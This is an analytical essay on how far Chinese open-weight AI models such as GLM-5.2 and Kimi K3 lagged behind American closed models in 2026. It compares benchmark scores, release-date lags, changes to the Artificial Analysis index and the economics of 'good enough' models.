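Zheng had strong reasons to be optimistic in that setting. GLM-5.2 was about two weeks old, and EFE's dispatch presents Zhipu as a leader of a new generation of Chinese models approaching the American frontier. The unsigned summary on ZOL FM credits the claim to unnamed researchers, which makes one employee's opinion look like a consensus. The summary gives no figure for the gap and no method of measuring it.

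Speaking mainly to other Chinese developers at AGI-Next in January, Tang warned that recent open releases might lead people to think Chinese models had overtaken American ones. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed. He joked that Chinese companies were "playing in open source" to make themselves feel good. He seems to have meant that rankings of open models make China look stronger than it is, because they leave out the strongest American systems. He offered no measurement of the gap.

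Two other speakers gave reasons for a lasting gap. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said American companies put a huge share of it into next-generation research, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said Chinese teams could usually reproduce a proven method within months but were reluctant to try unproven ones, such as long-term memory. If Yao is right, one would expect a lag of several months for as long as the new methods come from elsewhere.

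Zheng compared open models with closed ones, while Tang compared Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so the two comparisons were largely the same for the top models. They can differ for other models, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has published the weights of some of its models.

### Three ways to measure the gap

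The simplest measure of the gap between open and closed models is the difference in their test scores, but this depends heavily on how hard the test is. When the best models answer almost every question correctly, their scores have little room to rise, while weaker models' scores keep improving. The gap in scores then shrinks even if the difference in ability hasn't changed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a mistake to judge all past models by one set of tests.

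The gap can also be measured as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open model that matches it. When progress speeds up, the gap in months can shrink even as the gap in points grows. A six-point lead, for example, amounts to six months if closed models have been gaining one point a month, but only two months if they have been gaining three.

A third measure is the length of task a model can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. On SWE-Marathon, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 13%. If steps are independent and a job takes the test's median of 2,347 steps, those rates imply that Opus has an even chance of completing about 1,200 steps and GLM-5.2 about 800.

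The same results can thus mean that Opus leads by 13 points, is twice as successful, or has one and a half times the reach. If the best models' reach doubled every six months, that difference in reach would correspond to a lag of about three and a half months. People who disagree about the size of the gap may be using different measures.

### A lag worked out from release dates

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, on 27 August. Reports that month put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at 57 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 between 16 April, when Opus 4.7 came out, and mid-June, when Zhipu compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3-Flash therefore matched its score about two and a half to four and a half months after Opus 4.8 was released.

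Exact dates are available for another pair of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 57 points and called it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. That is a lag of 85 days. But Moonshot had only announced plans to publish K3's weights, so the lag was longer for anyone who wanted to run the model on their own machines.

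Matching one closed model is also different from catching up with the best. When K3 reached 57, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were already ahead of it. A company that always matched its competitor's last model three months later would never catch up.

### Keeping pace from January to May

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

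Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag under this lenient rule was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

The stricter rule can be very sensitive to small differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 when Zhipu released it on 7 April, which put it eight months behind GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.00. A tenth of a point more would have put GLM-5.1 ahead of GPT-5. The next comparison could then have been with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 in November, and the lag would have been less than five months. Epoch's range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07, so a tenth of a point is too small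 to be meaningful by itself. Averaging over many days reduces the effect of such jumps.

Epoch's scores also show how the gap in points changed with each release.

| Date in 2026 | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 March | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 9.5 |
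| 7 April | GLM-5.1, 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |

The gap between open and closed models was almost exactly the same at the end as at the start, because both gained a little over five points. It shrank by a third between 5 March and 20 April, but half of that improvement was gone three days later.

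Epoch had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly. Neither result supports the idea that the gap was closing rapidly, although both predate GLM-5.2 and Zheng's remark. They fit Tang's January warning somewhat better, since open models were improving quickly without getting closer to closed ones.

Other estimates from 2026 are similar. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long supported open-source software. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, a little over four months before GLM-5.2's weights came out. Mozilla and CAISI have opposite reasons to bias the result, which makes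 their agreement with Epoch more convincing, though the three did not measure the same abilities.

### GLM-5.2 and the summer surge

The newest results when Zheng spoke were much more encouraging than Epoch's. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 11 points more than GLM-5.1. The next-highest open models were MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both at 44, and Kimi K2.6 at 43.

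GLM-5.2 also came second on Code Arena, where people vote on web page designs. Code Arena may be the "major benchmark" on which Shen reported a global top-three place. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Open, affordable and Chinese* reported that GLM-5.2 had beaten Google's Gemini in tests but that other American models were still ahead.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence also found that the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives their figures as 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Zheng's claim was therefore a fair description of that month. Kimi K3 took third place on the Intelligence Index in July, so the trend continued at least until then.

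One part of that index, GDPval-AA, compares models on professional work and turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A panel of leading AI models judges the work, and human performance is set at 1,000.

| Model | GDPval-AA rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 |
| Kimi K3 | 1668 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1600 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1514 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1494 |
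| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 |

On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 63% of its comparisons with K3, but a customer who gave each model a single task would still often prefer K3's answer.

### How three points became twelve

Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times during 2026, so scores from different months aren't directly comparable. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on 30 April, lists Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Less than two months later, on version 4.1 of the index, they scored 43 and 44, reversing their order. The lower scores don't mean that either model got worse.

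The gap changed most sharply in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October, scored 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) described open models as closing in on the top. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, on which the same two models were 12 points apart.

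| Index version | Open model | Leading closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 version | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| Version 4.3, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| Version 5, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| Version 5, published weights only | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 32 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 26 |

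The last row matters most for Zhipu. Artificial Analysis counted K3.1 Pro as an open model, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights and had promised them by 4 November. GLM-5.3 tied for first among models that people could download, but it scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model that scored 36. Even on its low effort setting, which uses much less reasoning, Opus 5.5 scored 35 and beat GLM-5.3 at maximum effort.

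Version 5 replaced or revised much of the index. In FrontierCode 2.0, a new coding test, agents change real software projects, and a change counts only if a project's maintainer would accept it. In Terminal-Bench-Science, also new, agents carry out scientific research from the command line. Artificial Analysis removed three older tests, including GDPval-AA, on which Chinese models had done well in July.

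| Test | Best closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | 34% |
| CritPt, hardest questions (physics research) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | 45% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | 28% or less |

Opus 5.5 led K3.1 Pro by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10% of the index, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15%. These two tests account for almost seven points of the 12-point gap. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the best result among models with published weights was 13%.

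The larger gap has two plausible explanations. One is that version 5 bases 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers, and developers can't train towards questions they have never seen. Epoch had already warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The other is that the new tests cover different subjects and leave more room for the best models to pull ahead. We can't separate these effects using the overall scores. Either way, the three-point gap was a poor guide to how K3.1 Pro would do on unfamiliar work.

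The leading closed models improved again in November, when Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, seven points above Opus 5.5's October result, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. If the index did not change between measurements, Fable 5.2 was 33 points ahead of GLM-5.3 and 19 ahead of K3.1 Pro. Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 that month without benchmark scores, so its effect on the gap is unclear. In early December the best open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were still competing mainly with one another and with smaller or older closed models.

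### Whether the tests favour coding

Zhipu is best known for coding, so a ranking that weights coding heavily could make its models look closer to the frontier than they are. Coding also suits open developers because they can produce their own training exercises with checkable answers.

The June results don't fit this objection very well. GLM-5.2 gained 16 points over GLM-5.1 on CritPt and 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 7 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. It was also slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA. But it still scored only 21% on CritPt, so even a large gain could leave a lot of room for improvement.

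Version 5 offers better evidence because coding is only one of its four equally weighted parts, alongside science, knowledge work and general ability. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests. The model was furthest behind on expert questions and scientific research. The objection is partly right, because open models come closest to the frontier in some kinds of coding, but the FrontierCode results show that this isn't true of all coding.

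### Models the public can't use

Closed developers may also have stronger models than the ones outsiders can test. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and says this may lead it to underestimate the lag. On the hacking test ExploitBench, for example, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by about 17 points but trailed the restricted Mythos Preview by about 36.

One reply is that most people can't use an unreleased model, so a software company choosing between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 has no reason to consider a better system that exists only inside Anthropic. Developers of open models also test them before publishing, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, so some of their progress is hidden too.

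This reply holds for customers but not for the pursuit of AGI. Tang wants Zhipu to reach AGI, and a competitor could get there with a model it never sells. A private model can also help its owner build the next one. Zhipu's lag behind public models is therefore a minimum estimate of how far behind it is in pursuing AGI.

### Learning from closed models

Another objection is that open models may be close to closed ones because they learn from them. A developer can send a closed model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce the answers, and it usually breaks the closed company's terms of use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) mentions "claims about IP theft" as a familiar part of the argument over open models.

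Zhipu depended on closed models in a milder way when it used two of them to select solvable problems for GLM-5's training. This kept Zhipu from wasting effort on impossible problems, but it does not show that GLM-5 learned from the closed models' answers.

If open developers depend heavily on closed models, the lag could stay at several months for a long time. Each new closed model would make the next open one easier to build, but would also limit how far imitation could take it. Closed companies could lengthen the lag by restricting access or detecting large-scale copying.

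However, imitation can't easily explain why open models come first on some tests. K3.1 Pro led every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In July Kimi K3 ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated office work, with 53%, but by October Gemini 4 Argon had taken the lead with 78%. Open developers can evidently get ahead in particular areas, but so far they have found it hard to stay there. They also make real technical contributions. For example, GLM-5.2 uses an attention method from DeepSeek that closed companies can also study and adopt.

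### When a weaker model is good enough

Many buyers only need an open model that is good enough for the job, even if it doesn't match the newest closed one. Cloutier and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 reached that standard in 2026. They consider both models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above US$65 billion. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for economically valuable work in early 2025.

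Usage figures give this argument some support. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The dates are months apart and tokens differ in value, but people clearly use open models for more than experiments.

In January Yao had explained why businesses may still pay for the best model. Suppose an employee has ten tasks a day, and a strong model completes eight or nine of them while a weaker one completes five or six. The weaker model would still be useful if the employee knew which tasks it would get right. Otherwise somebody has to check all ten, which can easily cost more than the weaker model saves. Yao therefore expected the difference between strong and slightly weaker models to matter more over time.

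Both arguments can be right for different kinds of work. A programmer whose software has thorough tests will quickly find out when GLM-5.3 makes a mistake, and can try again cheaply. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a long contract may not notice a missing clause until it causes trouble. Open models may already be close enough for the programmer, while a lag of a few months could still decide which model the lawyer buys.
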